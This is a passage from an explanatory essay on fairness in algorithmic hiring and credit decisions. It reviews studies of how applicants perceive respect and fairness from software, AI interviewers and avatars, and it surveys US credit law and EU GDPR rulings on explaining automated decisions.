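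An organisation can also show respect or disrespect in how it presents people to others. Kiva is a nonprofit through which individuals lend small sums to borrowers around the world. In *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) held workshops with nine Kiva employees about the software that recommends loans to lenders, and identified measures that staff could use to monitor its effects on justice. They define interactional justice as whether people are "treated and represented fairly". How Kiva tells a borrower's story to lenders can affect her dignity, even if she never uses the software.

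Good design may not be enough for Ben, because the designers were thinking about applicants in general. A builder can show respect for a wheelchair user without ever meeting her by installing a ramp, because she only needs to get into the shop. But Ben wants the employer to consider what he in particular has done.

Another answer to the sceptic is that civil conduct is worth having whatever lies behind it. Ben can't see what a recruiter thinks of him, but a polite one at least spares him humiliation and prying questions about his marriage, and polite software can do the same. Many shop assistants are courteous because their employer tells them to be, and customers still prefer this courtesy to rudeness.

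Courtesy is valuable partly as evidence of what people think of us. When a recruiter spends ten minutes writing an applicant a personal note, it suggests that the applicant matters to her. A program can write thousands of such notes in an hour, so a note from a program is much weaker evidence that the applicant matters to anyone.

### How people rate their treatment

In 2022, Sarah Bankins and her co-authors tested whether people's sense of respectful treatment depends on who makes a decision or on its outcome. They asked 446 working adults in North America to imagine working for a fictional firm. A manager or an "AI algorithm" made a decision about them, such as whether to hire, promote or dismiss them, and the decision went either for or against them. Participants then rated how far the manager or algorithm had treated them with dignity and respect.

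People thought a manager had treated them more respectfully than an algorithm when the decision was good, but there was no significant difference when it was bad. People also gave higher ratings to an algorithm with good news than to a manager with bad news. Since Ben had bad news, a human decision might not have made him feel much more respected. But on a separate scale, with statements about being treated like an object, people reported feeling more dehumanised when an algorithm decided, whether the news was good or bad.

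When participants discussed algorithms, about 13 per cent of their points were that they had felt neither respected nor disrespected, often because they thought software was incapable of either. The figure for managers was 2 to 3 per cent. Participants who got good news tended to praise the decision as data-driven, while those who got bad news more often called the same data irrelevant or incomplete.

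*What algorithmic evaluation fails to deliver* (Chun, De Cremer and colleagues, 2024) compares respect with freedom from bias. Participants in two of its four studies had been through real job interviews. The table gives average ratings from 1 to 5.

| Participants | Respect: AI | Respect: human | Lack of bias: AI | Lack of bias: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 197 people rating a recent interview, by AI or by a human on Zoom | 3.91 | 4.61 | 3.88 | 4.39 |
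| 195 people whose interview had involved both, recalling one of them | 3.80 | 4.30 | 3.68 | 3.96 |
| 403 people imagining a performance report on themselves or another employee | 2.59 | 3.53 | 3.23 | 3.48 |
| 198 people imagining a company-wide performance review | 3.04 | 3.49 | 3.27 | 3.51 |

Every difference between AI and human was statistically significant except the one for bias in the last study. In the pooled results, the effect on respect was about twice as large as the effect on perceived bias (0.75 against 0.35), and the difference in respect remained when the researchers controlled for perceived bias. So an employer that convinced Ben its software was unbiased would have addressed only part of his complaint.

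Chun and colleagues also asked people in the last study whether the evaluation had considered their individual characteristics. AI scored 2.74 and a senior manager 3.23. In their statistical model, this perceived lack of individual consideration accounted for about 0.32 of the 0.45-point difference in respect. That fits Ben's wish for someone to consider him in particular. But the researchers measured individual consideration without varying it, which weakens the evidence. People who already felt disrespected may have concluded that the evaluation had overlooked them.

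Research on current employees has found something similar. *Perceived algorithmic evaluation and job satisfaction among older employees* found that algorithmic evaluation was related to job satisfaction mainly through a sense that the organisation dehumanised people, not through workload. The researchers recommend explanations, human oversight and ways to contest scores, but did not test whether these would help.

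### An interview with a voice agent

Chun and colleagues' participants were rating evaluations, and the results look different when software asks the questions and people do the judging. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied 70,884 applications for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants who had passed an initial screening to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent, Anna AI, disclosed at the start that it was artificial. A human recruiter reviewed every interview and made the hiring decision, and applicants knew this.

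Applicants rated AI and human interviews similarly for fairness and for how much the recruiter had valued their time. They were about equally willing to recommend the firm to a friend (8.97 out of 10 after an AI interview and 8.84 after a human one). They found the AI interviewer less natural. A smaller share reported gender discrimination after an AI interview (3.3 per cent) than after a human one (6.0 per cent), although only 84 people in the two groups reported any.

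Of the applicants who chose between interviewers, 78 per cent picked the agent, but they may have had reasons other than expecting more respect from it. They could talk to the agent at any time, even straight after getting the invitation, whereas a recruiter had to find a time. Chicago Booth, the business school where Jabarian works, also mentions that applicants may have expected a more objective and standardised interview. Some may have chosen tactically. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* says applicants choose the interviewer with whom they expect to appear stronger, and those who chose the agent had slightly lower scores on language and analytical tests.

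The survey may also have missed some of the people who disliked the agent most. About 5 per cent of AI interviews ended because the applicant was unwilling to talk to an AI. Only about 2,250 people answered the question about discrimination, while *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports 53,660 applications assigned directly to one interviewer or the other.

Still, the experiment gives reason to doubt that people always treat applicants better. The median AI interview covered nine topics, compared with five for the median human interview. A recruiter who ends the conversation after a few questions gives an applicant less chance to make their case than software that goes through the whole list. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) describe the AI agent's interviews as more consistent than the recruiters' but still responsive to each applicant.

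People may mind being judged by software more than they mind talking to it, which would reconcile these results with Chun and colleagues'. This is a guess, because the studies also differ in country, kind of job and method. To test it properly, a study would need to give everyone the same interview and vary only whether a person or software evaluates the answers.

### When the software has a face

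Some employers use software that has a human face as well as a voice. In *Skin-Deep Bias*, Lau, Stark and colleagues (2026) had 215 people in Britain, Germany and the United States take part in a short mock interview with a realistic video avatar. The avatar was Black or white and male or female, so it could match the participant's race, gender, both or neither. Afterwards, the avatar politely told every participant, in the same words, that they had not got the job.

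Before the rejection, people trusted the avatar about equally whether or not it looked like them. After it, those whose avatar was of another race were somewhat more inclined to think their ethnicity had affected their treatment (2.19 against 1.82 on a five-point scale). Both averages are low, but everyone received the same rejection, so people judged the same conduct differently depending on the avatar's face, which an employer may have chosen from a list of options.

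Participants rated the outcome's fairness at about 2.9 when the avatar matched them in both race and gender or in neither, and at about 2.6 when it matched them in only one. Lau and colleagues suggest that mixed cues lead to more scrutiny. The effect is small, and another study should confirm it before any employer chooses avatars on this basis.

The rejection surprised one participant, who said, "The interviewer told me my answers were good". Encouragement makes an interview more pleasant, but software that praises every answer will mislead applicants of any race about their chances.

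### Reading faces and the propriety of questions

Software can conduct a courteous interview and still violate the criterion of propriety. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* notes that a fluent conversation may include irrelevant questions or go beyond what the applicant agreed to. Software that infers emotions from an applicant's face or voice is a harder case, because it may collect improper information without asking a question.

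Suppose it would be improper for Ben's employer to ask whether he has anxiety. If a recruiter asks anyway, Ben knows and can complain or refuse to answer. If software infers anxiety from his expression while he talks about forklifts, the employer gets an answer of sorts that Ben can't refuse to give and may never find out about.

The usual criticism of such software is that it doesn't work, since people express emotions differently and a disability can affect someone's face or voice. This criticism concerns accuracy, and therefore procedure. The complaint about propriety would remain even if the software worked perfectly, and would arguably be stronger, because the employer would then learn something true that was none of its business.

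Researchers are trying to make such systems more accurate. *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* (2026) used recorded interviews with real applicants to a Taiwanese company. The applicants reported how they had tried to manage the impression they made. Software could recognise this from their facial expressions and head movements much better than human interviewers could. To get honest reports, the researchers promised that nobody who might influence the hiring decision would see the information, a promise that an employer using such software to select staff could not make.

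A defender could rightly reply that every human interviewer reads faces and that honesty is relevant to most jobs. But an interviewer can hardly avoid noticing that Ben looks nervous, whereas an employer has to decide to measure, record and count his nervousness. And the relevance of honesty doesn't justify every way of finding out about it, or employers could read applicants' private letters. If the employer doubts Ben's account of his last job, it can ask for a reference, which Ben will know about.

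Applicants' reactions support this objection. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues describe research in which Cassidy Pyle and her co-authors identified distributive, procedural and interactional injustices in the use of emotion-reading software in job interviews, particularly for marginalised groups. Pyle's team strongly advised employers not to adopt the software.

### A courteous rejection for Ben

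The employer's original letter to Ben said only that other candidates were a closer match. Suppose it now has a language model write its rejections, and Ben receives this instead:

"Thank you for the time and care you put into your application. We were impressed by your experience and considered it closely. This was a difficult decision."

The letter is kinder, and its first sentence is harmless, but the other two are false. Nobody was impressed, because nobody read Ben's application, and the software ranked it in less than a second. By Bies and Moag's criteria, the employer has become more polite but less truthful, and it still gives no justification. If Ben discovers how the employer made the decision, he may well feel more insulted than he did by the original letter.

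Tone matters, as Greenberg showed in his experiment with underpaid students, and a gentle letter may make the rejection slightly easier for Ben. An employer that sends automatic rejections should make them polite, but it shouldn't use politeness to suggest that someone considered Ben when nobody did.

Compare a plainer letter:

"A computer program ranked your application, and no one here has read it. The year missing from your CV lowered your ranking. If you ask by Wednesday, a recruiter will read your application and answer you by Friday."

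This letter might sting more at first, but it is truthful, gives a reason, and offers Ben the individual consideration he wanted. A language model could write it too, and make it warmer without making it false. But the main improvement in Ben's treatment would depend on the recruiter reading his application by Friday.

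## Is a decision fair because people feel that it is?

Ben might well rate the kind but false letter higher than the plain one. A survey could establish that, but not whether the employer had treated him fairly. Claims about how people judge a decision are descriptive, while claims about whether it meets the standards it should meet are normative.

A decision can be fair without people feeling that it is, or the reverse. Suppose the stranger's record on Ana's file is a loan repaid in full instead of an unpaid debt. It lifts her score from 595 to 610, the lender approves her, and she considers the decision fair. But the lender has judged her by another woman's record, while refusing people whose files correctly put them at 595.

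Suppose Ben's employer stops counting career gaps and sets every applicant the exercise based on a real shift. Two recruiters mark it without seeing any names. The employer interviews the best ten, and Ben comes fourteenth. He may feel cheated, because he knows he can run a warehouse, but the employer doesn't seem to have broken any rule of fairness.

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. The way people talk about fairness fits the first answer. If Ana learns in June that she was refused in March because of a stranger's debt, she will conclude that the refusal was already unfair in March, not that it became unfair when she changed her mind.

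### People who win think the contest was fair

Perceived fairness can differ from actual fairness, partly because people rate a decision as fairer when it favours them. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, measured this effect among workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They told the workers that the site was testing an algorithm for awarding a qualification that gives access to better-paid work.

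Each worker saw a table of the algorithm's error rates. In one version, the rates were close to 6.4 per cent for every group. In the other, they varied widely, for instance from 2.6 per cent for men to 10.7 per cent for women. The researchers then told each worker that the algorithm had examined their record and passed or failed them, but the result was random.

Failing lowered the 579 workers' ratings of fairness by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale, while unequal error rates lowered them by 0.40. For workers who had expected to pass, the researchers' statistical model predicts these average ratings:

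| | Similar error rates | Unequal error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 4.93 | 4.54 |
| Failed | 3.90 | 3.50 |

Workers who passed under a biased algorithm thus rated it as fairer than workers who failed under an unbiased one.

Part of this may be reasonable, since a worker who knows her record is good has grounds to think an algorithm that fails her is inaccurate. But workers who had expected to fail also gave lower ratings when they failed, even though the algorithm had agreed with their prediction.

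Ratings of equally biased algorithms also depended on who had built them. With the other features at their baseline settings, unequal error rates lowered the rating of an outsourced algorithm by about 1.07 points, but lowered the rating of one built by the organisation's own computer scientists by only about 0.10. Yet a woman whom the software wrongly fails is no better off if it was built in-house.

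### A process that makes bad news easier to take

People also accept a bad outcome more readily if the process seems fair. Robert Folger and his co-authors named this the fair process effect in 1979. In the 1990s, Kees van den Bos and his co-authors found that the effect is strongest when people don't know what others received. They then seem to judge their outcome by the procedure because they can't compare it with other people's. Ana and Ben are in this position, because neither sees the other applicants' files.

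Judging a decision by the procedure behind it makes sense if the procedure really is fair, since a fair procedure is some evidence that the result is right. But applicants mostly see the firm's description of the procedure.

Ochmann, Michels and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived algorithmic fairness*, tested the effect of a better description on people who think the decision is real. They invited 801 people in Britain to apply to join a fictitious company's pool of well-paid research participants. Applicants wrote a few lines about why the company should choose them, waited briefly, and then received an acceptance or rejection, which was also assigned at random.

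Each of the eight groups received either good or bad news and one of four descriptions of the decision-maker. Some applicants read that a human resources employee would decide, and others that an algorithm would. A third version added a short explanation of how the algorithm worked. In the fourth, the algorithm was called "Emily" and had a woman's face and a chatty style with emojis and typing errors.

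The table shows how many points each change added on a seven-point scale. The acceptance column compares accepted and rejected applicants who were assessed by the plain algorithm. The other columns show the effects of the explanation and of Emily on rejected applicants' ratings.

| Rating | Acceptance | Explanation | Emily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributive | 3.09 | 0.04 | −0.07 |
| Procedural | 1.37 | 0.21 | −0.25 |
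| Interpersonal | 1.28 | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| Informational | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

Acceptance had the largest effect on every rating, including those for courtesy and candour, although accepted and rejected applicants had gone through the same process. The explanation significantly raised only the informational rating, and Emily significantly raised only the interpersonal and informational ratings. Neither made the rejection itself seem fairer, so the fair process effect has limits, at least when the explanation is this short.

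### Do people think software is less fair than a person?

Ochmann and colleagues found no significant difference between the employee and the plain algorithm on any of the four ratings. Other researchers have found differences in both directions. In the first version of their review, Starke and colleagues identified 14 studies that compared the perceived fairness of human and automated decisions. In one, 54 per cent of respondents expected AI to decide more fairly and 33 per cent expected a human to. Students thought automated university admissions fairer than human ones, but in several studies of hiring and criminal justice, participants thought human decisions fairer. The published review covers 58 studies, almost all from Western democracies, so even a clear pattern might not hold elsewhere.

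*A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) pooled 73 samples with 24,578 people and found that, on average, people react somewhat worse to algorithms than to humans. *Four essays on reactions to algorithmic decision-making and their boundary conditions* (Moritz, 2025) gives the detailed figures. Having an algorithm decide correlated at −.13 with perceived fairness and at −.21 with interactional justice, the largest gap among the kinds of justice.

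A correlation of −.13 is small. If we picked one person at random from each condition, the person with the human decision-maker would give the higher rating about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference. The true effect seems to vary a lot between comparisons. By a rough calculation from Moritz's estimates of this variation, about three in ten comparisons would favour the algorithm, which would help explain why individual studies disagree. Most of the studies asked people to imagine a decision instead of giving them a real one.

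### Why the answers differ

Differences in the task explain some of the disagreement. In a 2018 experiment that Starke and colleagues describe, Min Kyung Lee found that people considered algorithms and humans equally fair at mechanical tasks, but humans fairer at tasks that seem to need human skills. In a later study by Rosanna Nagtegaal, people considered algorithms fairer for simple decisions and humans fairer for complex ones. If Ana follows this pattern, she might accept a program that adds up her debts but object to one that judges whether her business will last.

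Moritz did not find this pattern within personnel decisions. Reactions to the system, which include fairness and trust, were about as negative for CV screening (−.14) as for interviews (−.15). These tasks may be too alike to reveal a difference. The algorithm's role mattered more, with a correlation of −.16 when it decided alone and −.04 (not significantly different from zero) when it supported a human decision-maker.

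The outcome can reverse which decision-maker people consider fairer. *For me or against me?* reports six experiments with 2,794 people, who thought an unfavourable decision was fairer when it came from AI than from a human. They regarded AI as unemotional, which may have made it harder to suspect dislike or spite. The gap shrank when the researchers reminded people that AI can be biased. Rejected applicants in the study by Ochmann and colleagues also rated the outcome as slightly fairer when an algorithm had decided, but the difference of 0.26 points could easily be due to chance.

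It also matters whether the decision affects the person who rates it. An onlooker who reads about Ana has no loan at stake, so may be more impartial than she is. But the onlooker also can't recognise the stranger's debt, and has less reason to think hard about the case. In Moritz's figures, applicants and employees reacted negatively to algorithms (−.12 and −.13), whereas personnel professionals, who often use the software themselves, had no significant reaction (−.08). The differences between the groups were not significant, so they are only a hint. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, likewise concludes that judgements of fairness depend on the context and on people's social roles.

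People's past treatment also affects how fair they think a decision is. In an American study of policing, Black respondents rated automated decisions as fairer than human ones, but only when they felt the human decision-makers did not represent their group. Researchers who report only an average for the whole sample would miss this.

The same people may also answer differently before and after a decision. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer AI in Fairness-Related Decisions* describes an online experiment by researchers at the University of Portsmouth and the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition. Participants preferred an algorithm to a human as the decision-maker but then found its decisions less fair than a human's, so a firm could truthfully advertise either result.

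### Raising the rating without changing the decision

Firms have good reasons to want high fairness ratings. Studies reviewed by Starke and colleagues link perceived unfairness to less interest in a job and a greater willingness to sue. A firm can get these benefits by making better decisions, but it is often cheaper to make the same decisions look better.

The experiment by Ochmann and colleagues shows how easily false claims about a decision process can improve people's ratings of it. Their explanation told applicants that the algorithm would review their demographic details and "mindset" and compare them with earlier successful applicants. No algorithm did this, but people who read the explanation felt better informed. Emily promised to assess each applicant's fit but did not. She still raised rejected applicants' interpersonal ratings by about two-thirds as much as acceptance would have.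 The researchers told everyone the truth afterwards, but a firm using the same methods might not.

The paper also recommends that organisations "compensate" for perceptions of an unfair selection process with candid and respectful communication, though elsewhere it urges them to use algorithms only after thorough tests show that the outcomes are objectively fair. Without that condition, Ben's employer could follow the recommendation and keep penalising career gaps as long as its letters were candid and respectful. A candid letter would at least reveal the penalty, but if applicants are upset because the process really is unfair, the employer should change the process.

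Even true information can raise the fairness ratings of a questionable procedure. Juijn, Stoimenova and colleagues (2023), in *Perceived Algorithmic Fairness using Organizational Justice Theory*, asked online workers about hiring algorithms. The workers gave higher ratings when they learned how the algorithm decided than when they learned only what it decided, even when gender was one of its main inputs. They may have been giving credit for openness, which is a merit. But a single overall rating can't separate credit for openness from approval of the procedure, and an employer could present it as evidence of both.

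An organisation that tried to maximise ratings could also raise them by giving more people favourable decisions. On the figures from Wang and colleagues, a biased algorithm would get the same average rating as an unbiased one if it passed about 38 percentage points more people (0.40 ÷ 1.03). In practice the organisation might not need to pass more people, because applicants may not know about the bias. Ana's lender, for example, doesn't include error rates in its letters. Publishing more about the algorithm also made the workers react more strongly to bias, which gives a firm with a biased algorithm a reason to publish less.

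Naming a human reviewer might also help the firm by making its decisions seem fairer. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) found that a human decision-maker's profile affected perceived fairness by changing how able and honest people thought that person was. A lender could therefore make its decisions seem fairer by putting an experienced underwriter's name on its letters, even if she had only ten seconds to review each case.

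The greatest harm may be that satisfied applicants don't complain. If a warm rejection letter convinces Ana that the lender considered her carefully, she has less reason to ask for her credit file, and a stranger's debt listed there by mistake stays on it. A cold letter might have made her angry enough to check the file and find the error.

Some attempts to raise ratings are legitimate. An employer that starts treating applicants politely has improved their treatment, so higher interpersonal ratings are accurate. A useful test is whether applicants would still give the higher ratings if they knew the facts. Ben probably would not think as well of the kind letter if he knew them.

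### What perceptions are good evidence of

People's judgements of fairness still matter because they can show which considerations people value, including some that the usual measures leave out. In *The Human Must Remain the Central Focus*, participants explained in their own words why automated decisions in several invented cases seemed fair or unfair. The researchers identified 23 factors, which concerned the human side of the decision, the data, the social effects and the properties of the software. Demographic parity and equalised odds cover only a small part of these factors.

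In two studies of loan decisions, respondents judged how to divide money fairly between applicants with different chances of repaying. Suppose a lender has £10,000 for two people whose repayment rates are 90 and 60 per cent. It could give each of them £5,000, give everything to the better risk, or divide the money in proportion to the rates, as £6,000 and £4,000. Respondents thought the proportional division fairest. This is Adams's equity rule, with the repayment rate as the input. These judgements are useful evidence of what people consider fair, but they don't show whether the loans would meet the applicants' needs, for example if the person offered £4,000 needs £9,000 for a van.

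People's preferences between group measures vary. In a study of crime and skin-cancer predictions, demographic parity matched most respondents' choices best. When Juijn and colleagues asked online workers about hiring, the workers preferred equalising false negatives (rejections of suitable candidates) to equalising selection rates. This gives some support to the view that applicants care more about whether the software identifies merit than about how many people it selects from each group.

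Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* that people also consider why groups differ. Their 85 participants rated systems for detecting cancer in two racial groups. In one case, a model trained only on group A was 88 per cent accurate and one trained only on group B was 78 per cent accurate. Participants rated three possible final systems, with accuracies of 88 per cent for both groups, 83 per cent for both, or 88 per cent for A and 78 per cent for B.

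Participants preferred equal accuracy in the final system when the separate models were equally accurate, or when they had no information about those models. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants often considered it fairer to preserve the difference. Most participants probably knew more about data than the public does, since the researchers recruited through a computer science department, student residences and data-science groups.

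The raters were right to consider what caused the gap, because a gap that comes from a harder medical problem differs from one that comes from careless data collection. But it would be hard to defend rating a system with 88 per cent for group A and 78 per cent for group B above one with 88 per cent for both, which is better for group B and no worse for group A. So people may consider something relevant to fairness and still misjudge which system is fairer.

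Perceptions also bear on legitimacy, which also has a descriptive and a normative sense. An institution is legitimate in the descriptive sense if people accept its authority, so their perceptions are part of this kind of legitimacy. It is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to decide. Widespread resentment doesn't prove that a credit-scoring company lacks this right, but if people can't avoid the company's decisions, it should at least have to answer their objections.

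Finally, the people affected may notice wrongs that no metric reveals. Only Ana knows at a glance that the debt isn't hers, and a blind applicant discovers that an online test doesn't work with a screen reader, a fault that audits alone would miss. The job seekers who valued an appeal equally at every error rate may also have cared about something that error rates don't measure. But an employer that relied only on complaints would miss patterns that no single applicant can see.

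How much people's perceptions matter depends on the kind of fairness. Ana's feelings have no bearing on whether the debt is hers. The reactions of people like her come closer to settling whether a letter is insulting, because that depends partly on how they would reasonably take it. Whether an explanation is clear enough also depends on its readers, although they can feel that they understand a decision when they don't.

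### Should a fair system have to pass two tests?

In September 2026, Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues at the University of Mainz proposed in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* that an algorithmic system is fair only if auditors can verify its formal fairness from the data to the decision and the people subject to its decisions also assess it as fair.

The proposal is at an early theoretical stage. The team plans to review the literature, hold workshops for researchers from different fields, and interview applicants, caseworkers and developers before testing its ideas in experiments. The team expects people to judge a system by their understanding of how it works, which may be incomplete or wrong. People with little time or interest may also rely on superficial cues instead of examining the system.

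A decision can meet both conditions and still be unfair. Suppose Ana's lender has equal error rates for every group and sends friendly, clear letters that most applicants consider fair. The lender meets both conditions but refuses Ana because of a debt that isn't hers. A formal check on the accuracy of individual files might catch the mistake, but the two formal criteria the paper names, demographic parity and equalised odds, would not.

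The second condition does not seem necessary either. In the experiment by Ochmann and colleagues, applicants with the plain algorithm rated the outcome's fairness at about 5.6 on average if it accepted them and 2.5 if it rejected them. Suppose a system passes when the average rating is at least 4, the middle of the scale. If these averages held generally, any system that accepted fewer than about 47 per cent of applicants would fail however carefully it chose, including any system used to fill one job from 200 applicants.

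The proposal is more promising if the second condition concerns informed judgements instead of raw ratings. Lindermayr and colleagues want systems to support "well-calibrated" judgements. Information can change people's views a great deal. In one study of pretrial release decisions, respondents disliked the use of race and gender as inputs, but support rose substantially once they learned that including them could lead to better outcomes for minorities. Starke and colleagues also warn against designing systems solely according to popular opinion, since people may favour simple definitions of fairness because the alternatives are hard to understand.

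A firm could test whether fairness judgements are well calibrated by describing its real procedure to some volunteers and a seriously faulty version to others, and separately varying the tone of the letter. If the judgements are well calibrated, the fault should lower the ratings a lot, and the tone should affect only the ratings of courtesy. The workers in the study by Wang and colleagues would do badly on such a test, because a random result affected their ratings more than twice as much as the bias did.

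But fairness ratings can be well calibrated only if they match a standard of fairness that doesn't come from the ratings. The firm already needs that standard to decide which faults ought to lower the ratings. Perceptions therefore work better as a check on a system than as half of the definition of fairness.

For Ben's employer, that would mean asking applicants to rate the process and explain their ratings, both before and after they learn their results. The employer should report the answers of accepted and rejected applicants separately. If people with career gaps give the process unusually low ratings, the employer should investigate how its software treats gaps. Even if their ratings are high, the employer should find out whether gaps predict anything about the work.

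## Which notions of fairness does credit law enforce?

The law holds lenders to some standards of fairness, whether or not applicants notice violations. American credit law focuses on reasons for decisions, errors in credit files and discrimination. European law also gives people some power to contest automated decisions, but neither body of law gives anyone a right to a loan.

### The reasons an American lender must give

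Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating against women, and in 1976 extended it to race, religion, age and other characteristics. The act covers business loans as well as consumer loans, so it would cover a loan for Ana's van. A lender that refuses an application must send an "adverse action notice", normally within 30 days, which either gives the reasons or tells the applicant how to get them. According to a Senate report quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, lenders are less likely to discriminate if they have to explain their decisions, and the explanations help refused applicants learn where their credit falls short.

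The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Under Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules, it isn't enough to tell applicants that they failed the lender's internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score. Ana's first lender sent her a letter that gave no reason except that her score was too low, which would be illegal in the United States.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the regulation. Its official commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain why a factor predicts default, and it can choose how to identify the principal reasons. One accepted method compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and another uses the average for all applicants.

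The choice could matter a great deal to Ana. Her second lender starts everyone at 300 points, requires 500 for approval, and gave her 480. Suppose the averages are as follows.

| Factor | Ana | Applicants who just passed | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +260 | +290 | +270 |
| Missed payments | −20 | −10 | −10 |
| Debt | −60 | −80 | −30 |
| Score | 480 | 500 | 530 |

Compared with applicants who only just passed, Ana falls furthest behind on income, by 30 points, and does better on debt. Compared with all applicants, she falls furthest behind on debt. A letter citing either income or debt would be true and lawful, but only the one citing debt would lead her to discover that £1,000 of the debt recorded as hers belongs to someone else.

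### Complex models and the withdrawn guidance

In 2022 the CFPB told lenders that they must give specific reasons even when their model is too complex for them to understand. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) went further. Many lenders use a sample form with a checklist of common reasons, and the circular warned them against ticking the nearest box when the real reason isn't on the list. If an algorithm rejects someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be good enough. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would have to name something like the type of shop or goods.

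On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with many other guidance documents. It said in the Federal Register (2025) that it would now issue guidance only where doing so was necessary and reduced the burden on firms. It was also cutting its enforcement back to what statutes require, and thought that nobody had a strong claim to rely on guidance that was never binding.

The withdrawal did not change what lenders owe applicants. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the act and Regulation B, and the circulars only interpreted it. The CFPB's larger changes in 2026 also left the rules on notices alone, according to the National Consumer Law Center's (NCLC) *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. The NCLC is an advocacy organisation that opposes those changes, so it had no reason to play them down. The CFPB is now less likely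 to pursue a lender over a vague letter, but state attorneys general and other federal regulators also have enforcement powers, and applicants can sue.

A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, gives Ana a better way to challenge the stranger's debt. A lender that refuses her because of a credit report must give her the score it used and the key factors that lowered it, usually no more than four. It must also name the credit bureau and tell her that she can get a free copy of her file and dispute mistakes in it. The bureau then generally has 30 days to investigate a dispute. This right to dispute is procedural and roughly matches Leventhal's rules of accuracy and correctability. It covers only the facts in the file, so Ana can't use it to argue that the lender's model gives debt too much weight.

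In its 2025 notice, the CFPB also withdrew an advisory opinion about bureaus that match records to people by name alone, which could easily put one person's debt on another's file. The bureaus still have a statutory duty to take reasonable care over accuracy, but the opinion explaining how that duty applies to name matching is no longer in effect.

### A phone contract for 10 euros a month

In the European Union, the right to an explanation comes from data protection law. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people see the data an organisation holds about them. If the organisation uses the data for an automated decision, people can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this wording gave people a right to an explanation.

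The Court of Justice of the European Union decided in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, known in the case as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet classed her as a poor risk. When she asked how it had assessed her, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her information indicating that her credit standing was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

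The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain. The company went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret, and lost in 2019. The city of Vienna then declined to enforce the judgment, saying the company had already told CK enough, although the company had told her nothing new. She went back to court, and the Viennese judges asked the European Court exactly what the company had to tell her.

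The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how they led to the result. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse a company from explaining it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation).

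A letter that gave Ana three true counterfactuals but left out the effect of her postcode would fall short of this standard, because she could not understand from it which of her data the lender had used.

The Viennese court had also asked whether CK must be able to check that the explanation was true. An expert it had appointed wanted the company to disclose the formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and a list of scores calculated under the same rule over a year. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not give CK a right to all of this. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Austria could not exclude trade secrets from disclosure in advance, as one of its statutes did, because the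 interests must be weighed in each case.

This seems a sensible compromise between a company that wants to keep its method from competitors and an applicant who can't trust a summary, but it is slow. The Court answered more than five years after the Austrian judgment in CK's favour, so she did not receive timely reasons.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR regulates procedure by giving people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Where a lender relies on the contract or on consent, the applicant can still demand human intervention,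 express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide its own safeguards.

Credit-scoring companies could once avoid fully explaining their scores by arguing that lenders made the decisions. SCHUFA, the best-known German one, told a woman who had been refused a loan her score and, in general terms, how it calculated scores, but kept the weights secret. It argued that it had made no decision because the lender had refused her. But the lender had not calculated the score and could not explain it.

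The European Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023, when it held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. The European Court also read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition, so companies have to comply even if the applicant never objects.

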